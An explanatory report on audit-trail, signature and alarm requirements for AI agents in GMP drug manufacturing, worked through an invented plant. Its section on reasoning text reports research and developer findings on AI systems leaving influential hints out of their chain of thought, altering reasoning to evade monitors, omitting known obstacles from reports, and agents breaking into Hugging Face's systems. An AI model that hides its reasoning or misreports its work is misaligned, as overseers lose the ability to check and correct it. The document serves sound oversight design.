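Under the PIC/S draft, every user should have a unique, personal account, and shared accounts violate data integrity unless they are read-only. ProPharma notes that the 2011 annex does not mention shared accounts. Neither version covers service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs. An agent is not a person and can't have a personal account, so each plant has to find its own solution.

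Letting the agent share an account is easy but produces bad records. If the agent uses a planner's password, the trail records that she moved batch A at 02:11, when she was asleep. If the agent, the laboratory software and the warehouse system all write to the MES through one interface account, the trail doesn't show which of them made the change.

A record can also be misleading when a person accepts an agent's proposal. If the agent proposes a move and the shift leader clicks "accept", the MES treats the click as a manual interaction and logs only the shift leader as having made the change. Staff who later look for a pattern in the agent's decisions will not find these moves. The plant needs to record both the agent that proposed the action and the person who accepted it.

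The invented plant gives each agent its own service account, which no person can use to log in. The account has only the rights the agent's tasks require and no administrator rights, in line with two principles the draft sets for human users. Managers check it in the same periodic review as staff accounts. The account's key needs as much protection as a password, because anyone who has it can act as the agent, and the trail will attribute whatever they do to the agent.

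The audit trail must record the model version as well as the account name, since the same account may have run one model in March and another in October. TechnoLynx's *EU GMP Annex 11 Requirements for Computerised Systems in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* says the 2011 annex requires the identity of the "person (or system)" that makes a change, and extends this to changes of model version. Clause 9 of the annex does not contain those words, so this is a vendor's interpretation, but the advice is sound.

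An account can't be held responsible for an action. Under paragraph (j) of the eCFR text, companies need written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions initiated under their electronic signatures, and an agent has no signature. Each entry must therefore also record who or what authorised the action and identify an accountable owner, the manager responsible for the agent's operation. If a rule authorised the action, the entry gives the rule's version, and the approved document for that version contains the signatures. The entry must include the owner's name as well as the job title, because someone else may hold the job by the time an inspector asks.

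### The record, field by field

The table shows the plant's record for moving batch A by 8 hours. The plant and all names, numbers and dates in the table are invented. The agent first proposed a 14-hour delay. That proposal has its own record, which ends with a rejection because 75 hours exceeds the 72-hour hold time.

| Field | Entry for batch A |
|---|---|
| Action number | AG-118204 |
| Trigger | Failure alarm from press 2, 17 November 2026, 02:10:00 |
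| Inputs and their versions | Schedule 412; granules finished 14 November, 13:10; hold-time specification HT-31, version 4, for this product and strength; press 4 cleaned 16 November, 04:10; shift roster 47, version 2 |
| Agent | Account AGENT-SCHED-1; model 2.3; configuration 14 |
| Accountable owner | Maria Keller, head of production planning |
| Proposed action | Compress batch A on press 4 from 10:10 |
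| Reason given | Press 2 unavailable; earliest slot that passes all rules |
| Rule checks | Hold time 61 + 8 = 69 hours, limit 72: pass. Press clean for 30 hours at the start, limit 96: pass. Press 4 validated for this product: pass. Trained operator on shift: pass. Other batches moved: none. Warning level of 66 hours: exceeded, notify shift leader |
| Authorisation | Rule set SCH-7, version 3, approved 2 October 2026; no individual approval |
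| Old value | Press 2, 17 November, 02:10 |
| New value | Press 4, 17 November, 10:10 |
| Execution result | MES accepted the change; value read back and correct; schedule 413 issued |
| Notification | Sent to the shift leader, Jonas Brandt, at 02:11:08; acknowledged at 02:19:30 |
| Times | Proposed 02:11:04; checked 02:11:05; executed 02:11:07; all UTC+01:00 |

Recording the version of each input lets someone repeat the check later. In the case Kayla Britt described, an agent compared a result with an approved limit for the wrong strength of the product. Nobody can notice such an error if the entry contains only "hold time: pass". If it also gives the specification's number and strength, a reviewer can compare them with the batch.

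The proposed action and the execution result need separate fields because a command can fail. The MES may reject it, or the connection may break after the MES makes the change but before it sends confirmation. If the agent then sends the command again, it could move the batch twice. The plant's software therefore reads the value back from the MES and records it.

The old value in the agent's command can be wrong too. Suppose the agent reads the schedule at 02:10:20 and a planner changes it at 02:10:50. By 02:11:07, that value is out of date, and the command would overwrite the planner's change without anyone noticing. The invented plant's MES carries out a command only if the current value still matches the old value in the command. Otherwise the agent has to start again with the new schedule.

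When someone reverses the move in the morning, the system adds a new entry and leaves the first one unchanged. The reason field formally meets the draft's requirement to record "why", but the agent's stated reason may not be the true one. The trigger and the rule checks are more reliable because they come from other software.

### Protecting the log

Part 11 requires the trail to record actions "independently". An agent that writes its own log can leave out an action or describe it wrongly, so in the invented plant the program that checks the rules writes the entries. It can add entries but can't change or delete them. The agent supplies its proposal and reason as text and has no access to the log. The administrator who maintains the log does no GMP work, as the PIC/S draft requires.

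The checking program writes to the log twice for each action. Just before it sends the command to the MES, it records the proposal, the checks and the authorisation, and afterwards it adds the result. If the server crashes in between, the log contains an authorised action without a result, and staff know to look in the MES. If the log is unavailable, the program sends no command. This rule loses some production time, but without it the agent could keep working during an outage and nobody could reconstruct what it did.

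The times are useful only if the clocks match. If the MES clock were 90 seconds slow, the MES would record the move of batch A at 02:09:37, before the press failed. All the plant's servers therefore get their time from one source, and software raises an alarm when a clock drifts by more than a second.

The time zone matters at a plant that works at night. In central Europe, clocks go back from 03:00 to 02:00 on the last Sunday in October, so 02:10 occurs twice. An entry for 02:10 without an offset from UTC could refer to either time. A program that subtracts local times across the change would count one hour too few, so granules that had waited 73 hours would appear to meet a 72-hour limit.

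#### Hash chaining

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, 256 bits in the case of the common function SHA-256. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same number. Each entry in the chain gets a hash that also depends on the one before:

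*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the *n*th entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, ‖ means the two are joined end to end, and H is the hash function.

A toy version shows the effect. Instead of SHA-256, take seven times the previous hash plus the new entry and keep the last two digits. If the starting value is 0 and the entries are 8, 63 and 1, the hashes are:

- 7 × 0 + 8 = 8
- 7 × 8 + 63 = 119, which gives 19
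- 7 × 19 + 1 = 134, which gives 34

If someone later changes the first entry from 8 to 14, the hashes become 14, 61 and 28. The last hash no longer matches the 34 that the plant stored, even though the last entry hasn't changed.

An administrator with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, and the chain would still look consistent. Deleting the last ten entries also leaves a valid chain. The plant can detect both if it regularly copies the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't reach. Every hour, the invented plant sends it to a system run by the quality unit, so the administrator could still falsify up to an hour of entries without detection.

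A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If a moisture sensor was faulty, the chain preserves the wrong reading. It proves the order of the entries but not their times, which depend on the clocks. It also can't reveal actions that were never logged.

The draft does not require hash chains. It mentions a hash only to tie an ink signature to an electronic record, and a checksum to verify data when a plant archives them. A plant that keeps its log on a system with strict access rights may reasonably decide that hourly copies to a second system are enough.

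### Following one action through several systems

Moving batch A changes data in several systems. The scheduling software replaces schedule 412 with 413, and the MES changes the press and the start time. At 10:10, the controller of press 4 loads the settings for batch A, and the press's equipment log gets an entry. Each system has its own audit trail and account names. Because the agent's command passes through the scheduling software, the MES may log the change under that software's account, with no record of the agent.

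The invented plant solves this by sending the action number, AG-118204, with every command and storing it in every trail. A reviewer can then trace the batch record to the agent's decision, and the decision to every value it changed. If an old press controller has no field for the number, staff have to match its entries by batch number and time, which again depends on the clocks. Copying the number by hand is a poor substitute, and the draft states a preference for validated interfaces over manual transcription for critical data.

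Linked logs also help catch changes that were never logged, which a hash chain cannot detect. Every night, a program compares the number of MES changes made from the agent's account with the number of executed actions in the agent's log. If the MES has 81 changes and the log has 80 actions, one change bypassed the log, and someone has to find out how.

All this assumes that the MES logs changes arriving through an interface as thoroughly as those people type. A buyer should test this before signing the contract. *Audit Trail-Deviations in the course of Inspections* attributes many inspection findings on audit trails to software suppliers not providing what the EU's Annex 11 requires.

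### Which technical traces are GMP records

An agent produces far more data than the record above contains, including intermediate text, retries and server messages. The rules do not list which of these count as GMP records. According to GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates*, the draft of Chapter 4 has an annex of example documents, such as batch records, validation protocols and test methods, but these are of little help with an agent's traces. The European Commission's veterinary regulation has a more useful criterion, requiring records of activities that may "directly or indirectly" affect product quality. Under this criterion, an agent's trace is a GMP record if the plant needs the trace to show how it made a batch or that the agent stayed within its limits.

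| Trace | GMP record? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that change a batch, a setting or a status, with their results | Yes | They document the change itself |
| Inputs and limits behind the decision | Yes | Nobody can check the 69 hours without them |
| Results of the rule checks | Yes | They show that the action was inside the limits |
| Approvals and reviews by people | Yes | They show who took responsibility |
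| Versions of the model, configuration and rules | Yes | They connect the action to the tests that justified it |
| Rejected proposals | Yes, if the plant uses them to monitor the agent | They changed no data but may reveal a problem |
| Text that the model wrote before its proposal | Yes, if the plant relies on it as the reason | Otherwise it is a by-product |
| Server load, retries, network messages | Normally no | They have no bearing on the product unless something goes wrong |

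Under draft Annex 22, a plant may test a model less thoroughly if the model advises an operator who makes the decision, but the plant should then keep records of the operator's reviews. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the operator may need to review or test every output, depending on how critical the use is and how well the plant has tested the model.

For alarms, the PIC/S draft requires a log of each alarm, the time it was acknowledged, and the name and role of the user who acknowledged it. It describes an acknowledgement as confirmation that the alarm "has been seen" and that appropriate action will follow. An agent may use the alarm from press 2 as a trigger, but if it also acknowledges the alarm, the alarm will appear in the log as dealt with even though no person knows about it. The invented plant therefore doesn't give the agent the right to acknowledge alarms.

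A file can fall under GMP even if it is called "technical". If an investigation of batch A relies on a network message to explain why the agent received a reading late, the message becomes part of the investigation and has to be kept with it. The invented plant deletes server messages after 90 days, which is longer than it normally takes to release a batch. Staff can stop the deletion when they open a deviation.

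### Retention and storage

An audit trail has to last as long as the record it belongs to. For most US batch records, section 211.180 sets the period at one year after the batch expires. The EU requires one year after expiry or five years after certification, whichever is longer, so the five-year period applies unless the shelf life is more than about four years. For a batch used in clinical trials, Regulation 2017/1569 requires at least five years from the end of the last trial that used it, and nobody knows that date when the plant makes the batch.

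If an agent's action affects several batches, the plant must keep the entry until the last batch's retention period ends. The European Commission's veterinary regulation requires plants to keep the raw data from a process validation at least as long as the records of every batch whose release relied on it, and the guide for human medicines gives much the same advice. It makes sense to treat an agent's test results and old rule sets the same way, because an entry that refers to rule set SCH-7, version 3, is of little use in 2031 if the plant deleted that version in 2028.

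The PIC/S draft calls for protecting the data and their audit trails against changes and deletion after release, for example by making them read-only or archiving them. People should still be able to search and sort them. This can be difficult when the plant replaces its MES after four years and the old log still needs the old software.

The storage itself is cheap. Suppose each of the invented plant's 80 daily actions takes up 200 kB:

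80 × 200 kB = 16 MB a day

16 MB × 365 = 5,840 MB, or about 5.8 GB a year

Five years of records come to about 29 GB, and three copies to about 88 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Most of the 200 kB is input data, since the fields in the table above need only a few kilobytes. Sensor readings can exceed that allowance. Fifty sensors read once a second, at 8 bytes a reading, produce 480 kB in twenty minutes. The plant can store one reading per sensor every five seconds with the action, which takes 96 kB, and refer to the historian for the rest, provided the historian keeps its data as long. Many historians thin out old readings, and the plant would have to switch that off for any data an agent's decision relied on.

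## Recording why the agent acted and reconstructing it later

The record for batch A gives a reason, "earliest slot that passes all rules", which the agent supplied itself. Reviewers should look closely at that field. Under the PIC/S draft of Annex 11, a key element of an audit trail review should be "to verify the reason why a change is made". The Danish Medicines Agency (2024) quotes OECD guidance on laboratory safety studies in its slides: "Reason for changes must be given."

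These texts assume that whoever made the change knows the reason and can state it. ECA Academy's *Audit Trail Review for Devices with "Standard Audit Trail" Functions* expects that software will need configurable menus from which users select a reason. An agent could also select from such a menu or write a fluent paragraph. Either would fill the field, but the reviewer would still have to find out whether the entry is true.

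### Four possible entries for the dryer

When the invented plant's dryer goes from 60 to 63 °C, four different things could go into the reason field.

One is the triggering condition, in this case a moisture trend heading above the limit. The readings are in the historian, so a reviewer can check them years later. They prove that the dryer needed attention, but not that 63 °C was the right response.

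The plant could also record the rule that permitted the change and the rule's version. This proves that the action was within limits that named people had approved. The rule would also have permitted 61 or 62 °C, so it doesn't explain why the agent chose 63.

The model's written explanation might be "moisture is rising because the air filter is clogging". This proves only that the model produced those words. A technician can inspect the filter to check whether the statement about the dryer is correct, but the inspection won't show whether the filter influenced the model's output.

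Finally, a technical attribution calculates how much each input contributed to a model's output, but it gives no information about the dryer itself.

At the invented plant, the moisture model that calculates the set point would produce the attribution, and the language model would write the explanation. If the plant put the language model's text in the reason field, the recorded reason for the change would come from a model that had no part in it.

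### Feature attribution with SHAP and LIME

Section 8 of the PIC/S draft of Annex 22 covers explainability. When a plant tests a model for a critical application, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to each decision. Where applicable, the plant should use techniques such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps, and people should review the features before approving the test results.

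The review can catch a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose a camera model is trained to reject cracked tablets, but most of its training pictures of cracked tablets also show a lamp's reflection. The model could score well in the test and fail when someone replaces the lamp. A heat map that highlights the reflection instead of the crack would reveal the problem. The draft calls for such attributions during testing, but not for every decision the model makes in operation.

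SHAP stands for Shapley Additive Explanations. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, a way of dividing a joint gain fairly among players. Here the players are the model's inputs. Let *n* be the number of inputs and *v*(*S*) the model's prediction when it has tonight's values only for the inputs in the set *S* and typical values for the others. The contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

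where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. In practical terms, one adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the prediction changes when input *i* joins, and takes the average.

Suppose the invented plant's moisture model has only two inputs, feed rate and airflow. With typical values for both, it predicts 2.0% moisture. With tonight's feed rate and typical airflow it predicts 2.3%, and with tonight's airflow and a typical feed rate 2.1%. With both of tonight's values it predicts 2.6%. There are two possible orders, so:

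- Feed rate: ½ × (2.3 − 2.0) + ½ × (2.6 − 2.1) = 0.4
- Airflow: ½ × (2.1 − 2.0) + ½ × (2.6 − 2.3) = 0.2

The contributions add up to 0.6, the difference between tonight's prediction and the typical one. An engineer would find this result plausible. If the model had the shift number as a third input and most of the 0.6 came from it, the engineer would have good reason to reject the model.

Two inputs require four predictions, but 20 require 2²⁰, or about a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. The result also depends on what counts as typical, since a reference taken from humid summer months would give different contributions for the same night. An attribution covers only the model's inputs, so if a clogged filter reduces the airflow, it assigns the 0.2 to airflow rather than to the filter.

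LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near a single case. The software might create 500 slightly different versions of the 02:10 readings and run the moisture model on each. It then fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the real readings. In that formula, moisture might rise by 0.05 percentage points for each extra kilogram of granules an hour. The formula holds only near those readings. Because the software varies the readings at random, a second run can give a somewhat different formula unless the plant fixes the random seed. Digital Journal calls SHAP the more robust of the two methods.

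Both methods work best with a fixed list of named inputs and a single output, such as a moisture value or "reject", and a language-model agent has neither. Its input may be several thousand words of alarms, procedures and notes, and an attribution that gives the word "filter" a score of 0.03 isn't useful. It's also unclear which output to explain, because the agent may have checked a sensor, searched the maintenance log and compared two procedures before it proposed anything. By the fifth step, much of its input is text it wrote in the first four, so an attribution for that step mostly points to the model's own words.

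Drapeau accepts that attribution is useful when the relationship between inputs and outputs is tractable enough. He warns that with large language models, a plausible explanation can be worse than none if it makes people more confident than the evidence justifies.

### Do written explanations disclose what influenced the answer?

Many current language models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a log of how the model reached its decision, so a plant may be tempted to file it as one.

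Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether that text mentions what changed the answer. The study used 12 reasoning models with public weights and 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with one that pointed to a wrong answer, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favoured it or that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged this.

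This happened in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them and otherwise left it out, even though it had apparently changed the answer. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference to it.

Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a supposedly leaked answer key, 53.9% when it came from the professor and only 35.5% when it was their own supposed earlier answer. The last figure is the most worrying for a factory, because an agent that reads its notes from previous shifts constantly sees its own earlier answers. If it chooses 63 °C mainly because it chose 63 °C last week, it may well cite only moisture in its explanation.

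Young also used a cruder keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A plant that stores only the agent's final message would therefore lose much of what the reasoning discloses.

These percentages depend heavily on the counting method. A second method, which accepted certain keywords as sufficient and had a panel of models judge the rest, gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because a model can mention the professor without conceding that it followed the advice. Some of the switches may also have been chance, since each model answered each question only once without a hint. The models were also answering exam questions, which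 is a very different task from running a dryer.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly better at naming such cues than models without a reasoning step. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful explanations also occur in more natural settings, without planted hints. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that carried over to a factory, an agent's explanation would be least complete when it had followed good advice.

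*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. The paper, which used small models, also warns that a model may mention a hint in a final check even if the hint played no part in its reasoning. The objection has some force because every explanation leaves something out, but an investigator who wants to know whether a shift leader's remark changed a temperature needs the detail that such an explanation omits.

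### What developers report about their newest models

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe three ways reasoning text can mislead. The model may reach an answer first and write a justification afterwards. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, but produce words that don't reflect it. Or its choice of words may encode information that a reader can't see. Each problem requires its own test, and none of the three leading developers they audited publishes results for all the tests.

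Developers' statements have become more cautious. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI tested whether the model could alter its reasoning text on instruction. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% and 1.7% for two earlier models. In some of its successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning text, only commands to other software.

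Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind calls monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but still considers the model's reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less of it in more powerful models. These results come mainly from the developers' private evaluations, so outsiders can't easily check them.

A model that can alter its reasoning text does not necessarily use that ability to deceive. The Russian business outlet Инк reports OpenAI research in which models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. According to the same report, a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning and is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute. The extra compute would be reasonable for a plant whose agent makes only 80 decisions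 a day.

Most of this research concerns sabotage and hacking, but simple omissions are more relevant on the shop floor, where a dryer agent has no obvious motive to hide anything. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these later models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". If an agent corrected the dryer but left out that one sensor hadn't responded, its record would be neat but misleading.

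The reasoning text is still worth keeping. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, who led one of the independent investigations, said the work would have been much harder without the reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Investigators can use reasoning text as a lead to check against other evidence.

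A plant can also accidentally make the text less useful. In one OpenAI test, Astra wrote shorter reasoning when told about the monitoring, so telling an agent in its prompt that inspectors will read every word might be counterproductive. Davies and Bearman warn that training a model to avoid certain content in its reasoning can teach it to hide that content without changing its behaviour. A plant should therefore not train its agent to write tidier explanations.

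### Replay and recording

If the plant can't tell from the explanation why the agent acted, it could try running the agent again. An exact replay requires the same model and settings, the same version of every input, and the same tool responses. For a language model, the hardware and the way the server groups requests must also match, since both can affect the output.

The tools' responses are difficult to reproduce because the MES no longer contains the schedule as it stood at 02:10. The plant can store each response and play it back when the agent makes the same request. But if the agent takes a different path, such as requesting the maintenance log first, there may be no stored response, in which case the replay has to stop.

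A rented model may not be available at all, because suppliers retire old versions, often well before a batch record's retention period ends. They can also change a model without changing its name. Young could not rule out that DeepSeek-R1 had been updated behind the commercial interface since an earlier study tested it. Drapeau adds that the supplier may also change hidden instructions and safety filters. EMA asked the experts at its Annex 22 workshop how manufacturers could track such changes in cloud-based AI.

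A plant that runs its own model can archive it. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 GB, which is cheap to keep, but it is harder to keep a server and software that can still run it in 2031.

If a language model proposes 63 °C again in a replay, this shows that it can reach 63 °C from those inputs, but not that it reached it the same way the first time. Replay is more useful for testing how a proposal would have changed with different inputs. Suppose the invented plant suspects that a note from last week influenced a proposal. It applies Young's experiment to its own agent, running it 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. The agent proposes 63 °C in 19 runs with the note and in eight without it, so the note clearly affects the proposal, whether or not any of the explanations mention it.

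Recording means storing the inputs, tool responses, proposals and results as they occur. The record remains usable after the supplier retires the model, and an inspector can read it without running anything. However, it can't show what the agent would have done without a particular input, such as a note, or recover an input that nobody stored.

A regulated plant has to put recording first because it preserves what happened and replay depends on it. The invented plant records every action but preserves only its moisture model for replay, since that model is small, frozen and deterministic. A single rerun should reproduce the original prediction, and a different result means something has changed.

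### The reason field for the dryer

A workable rule is to list checkable facts and permissions first and put the model's account below them, labelled as its own statement. Software can sometimes verify a claim in that account, which can then move to the upper part. For example, the agent's stated reason for moving batch A was "earliest slot that passes all rules", and a program can check this by testing every earlier slot on every press. If one passes, the stated reason is false and a person should review the decision.

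For the dryer, the invented plant fills the field in this order:

| Entry | Content | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two sensors agree; moisture heading for 2.6% by about 02:20, limit 2.5% | Compare with the historian |
| Calculation | Moisture model 1.4 predicts 2.6%; (2.6 − 2.0) / 0.2 = 3 °C | Rerun the stored model and repeat the sum |
| Permission | Rule set DRY-4, version 2: new value between 57 and 64 °C; change of no more than 3 °C in 30 minutes; airflow and feed rate in the validated region; first change in this direction | Read the approved rules and repeat the checks |
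| Attribution (optional) | Feed rate +0.4 points, airflow +0.2, compared with a typical 2.0% | Recalculate from the stored reference values |
| Statement by the language model, unverified | "The inlet filter may be clogging. Inspect it." | Inspect the filter |

The calculation shows why the dryer went to 63 °C and not 62, which the trigger and the rule don't explain. The plant can explain this only because a formula chose the number. If a language model had chosen it, the calculation row would be empty, and the only explanation would be the unverified statement at the bottom.

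If a technician inspects the filter at 06:30 and finds it clean, the plant adds the finding as a new entry. The reason for the temperature change is still valid because neither the calculation nor the permission relied on the filter, but staff now have to find out why the moisture was rising.

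## Who must sign, and before or after the action

Nobody signed the change when the invented plant's dryer went to 63 °C at 02:11, but people had already signed rule set DRY-4, which permitted it. Whether an advance signature is enough depends on which decisions the law requires people to make. Since April 2026 it has also depended on how you read an FDA warning letter, which some lawyers take to require a person to approve everything an AI agent produces.

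### The approvals that the law requires

US law requires people to sign before, during and after production. Before production, *§ 211.186 Master production and control records* in the eCFR requires one person to prepare, date and sign the master record for a product, and a second person to independently check and sign it. The section specifies a full handwritten signature, but Part 11 lets a plant use an electronic one. Section 211.22(c) of the eCFR also requires the quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects the identity, strength, quality or purity of a drug. Rule set DRY-4 sets the dryer's maximum temperature, which affects how wet the granules are, so the quality unit has to approve it.

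During production, the plant mostly has to identify people rather than get their approval. eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* requires the batch record to name the people who performed each significant step and those who directly supervised or checked it. An operator who raises the dryer from 60 to 63 °C by hand needs no permission from the quality unit if the master record allows that range. If the operator departs from the written procedure, section 211.100 requires the plant to record and justify the deviation. That section doesn't specify who must write the justification, but the quality unit will see it later because the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 211.192 Production record review* (2019) requires the unit to review and approve all production records before the plant releases a batch.

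The quality unit can also act before then. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives it authority to approve or reject in-process materials, which include the granules of batch A and the uncoated tablets of batch C.

In the EU, a Qualified Person (QP) certifies each batch before release. The QP certifies the batch rather than approving each of the agent's actions, but needs to know what the agent did because its actions affected the batch. Under the draft Annex 11 that the European Commission published for consultation, the results of any audit trail review that directly affects release should be available to the QP at the time of the decision. The plant should complete the review before release unless it can justify the risk of discovering an unwarranted change later.

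### When a machine performs the step

US plants need fewer people for a step when equipment does the work. Normally, a second person examines each container of a weighed ingredient to make sure that the quality unit released the ingredient and that the weight and label are correct. If automated equipment does the weighing, one person is enough, according to the copy of section 211.101 on CustomsMobile. eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* allows the same reduction for several other operations, including yield calculations and equipment cleaning logs, if one person checks that the equipment worked properly.

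FDA introduced this relief in 2008 and limited it to production. The agency received requests in three comments on the rule to extend the relief to laboratory data, but it declined, R&D World reports. A plant that uses an agent to evaluate laboratory test results therefore still needs a second reviewer.

An older policy is more generous to computers. FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1987), first issued in 1982, deals with batch records in which the "person" performing, supervising or checking a step is a computer system. FDA accepts this if the plant does three things:

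- It documents that the program contains adequate checks, and how well the program performs.
- It validates the program's performance.
- It records specific checks of the initial step, any branching steps and the final step.

The plant must also show that the computer examines the same conditions a person would, at least as accurately. That could be difficult for a scheduling agent. A planner who moves batch A might walk past the container and notice that the granules have clumped. The invented plant's scheduling rules check hold time, cleaning, validation and staffing, so they would miss the clumps unless a sensor reported them.

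Branching steps are a problem too. Engineers can list the few points where a fixed program branches, but an agent chooses what to do next at almost every point. Under the 1982 policy, a plant would have to record checks of nearly everything the agent does.

FDA still lists the policy as final, but the 2008 amendment takes precedence because it is a regulation. The amendment calls for a person to check the step, so having a second AI agent check the first would probably not satisfy it. The plant has more freedom in deciding how closely that person must check, because section 211.68 bases the degree and frequency of checks on a computer's inputs and outputs on the computer's complexity and reliability. At the invented plant, the significant step is drying a batch. An operator reviews the dryer's data once, after batch B has left the dryer, and the record names the operator as the checker for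 the whole step, including any set point changes.

### What makes an electronic signature valid

Under Part 11, each electronic signature must belong to one individual, who may not share it or pass it on. Unless it is biometric, it needs two components, such as a user name and a password. The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, for example "review" or "approval". The plant must link the signature to the record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means.

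Under the European Commission draft, users should authenticate again in full when they sign, with at least the same security as when they logged in. If they sign several records in immediate sequence, a password or a biometric check is enough after the first one. A smart card or a PIN alone isn't acceptable, and neither is relying on the earlier login. Where applicable, the system should ask for the meaning of the signature. The signature should be permanently linked to the record, and a record changed after signing should clearly appear as unsigned.

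This permanent link is especially useful with agents because they revise plans easily. Suppose a production manager at the example plant signs a plan to start batch A at 10:10, and at 04:00 the agent moves the start to 10:40. The plan should now appear as unsigned, and the manager has to review it again. Without this control, the manager's signature could stay on the revised plan, and the plant could carry it out even though nobody had approved the change.

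Part 11 defines an electronic signature as the legally binding equivalent of an individual's handwritten signature. An agent could perform every technical step of signing, such as entering a stored user name and password and selecting "approval" from a menu, but it isn't an individual, and nobody can hold it to what it signed. The draft annex similarly calls for a login method that identifies the user with a high degree of certainty, and a manager's password can't do that if an agent signs with it.

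Software routinely signs messages with a cryptographic code, confusingly called a digital signature, which shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't been altered since. Adding such codes to the agent's log entries would be sensible, but they don't show that anyone approved the action.

### May an agent acknowledge a critical alarm?

The alarms section of the draft Annex 11 doesn't mention agents. It allows only "users with appropriate access privileges" to acknowledge critical alarms, which are those that may affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. An administrator could give an agent's account these privileges, so a plant might argue that the agent qualifies as a user.

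The rest of the European Commission draft weakens that argument. It lists acknowledging alarms alongside executing electronic signatures as something users do manually. The person who acknowledges a critical alarm should add a comment explaining why. Most importantly, the draft requires an alarm when a user must take a specific action to protect the product, the patient or the data, and an alarm that reaches only the agent doesn't serve that purpose.

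If software can fully handle an event, the plant may not need an alarm for it. At the invented plant, a moisture forecast of 2.6% that the dryer then corrects is logged as an event. If press 2 fails while batch A's granules are waiting, that triggers an alarm because someone has to repair the press. The plant must justify how it separates alarms from logged events and control any change to that distinction through an approved procedure.

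The agent can still help with critical alarms by grouping them and attaching the relevant readings before the shift leader acknowledges them, which is useful when one press failure may set off thirty alarms. The draft's restriction covers only critical alarms, so the agent could acknowledge a noncritical one, such as an alarm about an empty carton magazine. For critical alarms, the plant should periodically review whether authorised users responded in time. If an agent acknowledged every alarm within a second, the recorded response times would look excellent but would no longer show how quickly people responded.

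### The Purolea letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected the company from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent it a warning letter on 2 April 2026. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the investigator found insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading-bay door that exposed manufacturing to the outside when open. The company had released products without testing them for microbes and had relied on its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that the tests were reliable. Its quality unit had not ensured that staff reviewed batch records before release.

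The company told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. FDA concluded that the company had failed to review the specifications, procedures and master records that the AI wrote, which violated section 211.22(c). The investigators also found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When they pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known validation was required because the AI agent had never told it.

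Purolea had stopped producing drugs by the time FDA sent the letter. If it resumes production and uses AI for CGMP activities, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA based this requirement on the adulteration section of the drug statute and referred to sections 211.22 and 211.100. It also asked how Purolea would verify products still on the market and within their expiry dates.

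The letter concerns documents and advice about the rules, not machine actions. It is also weak evidence of how FDA would treat a well-run plant, because a company with insects on the premises and no process validation would very likely have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* notes that FDA's earlier letters about AI dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device. Purolea was the first company FDA warned about using AI as a compliance tool.

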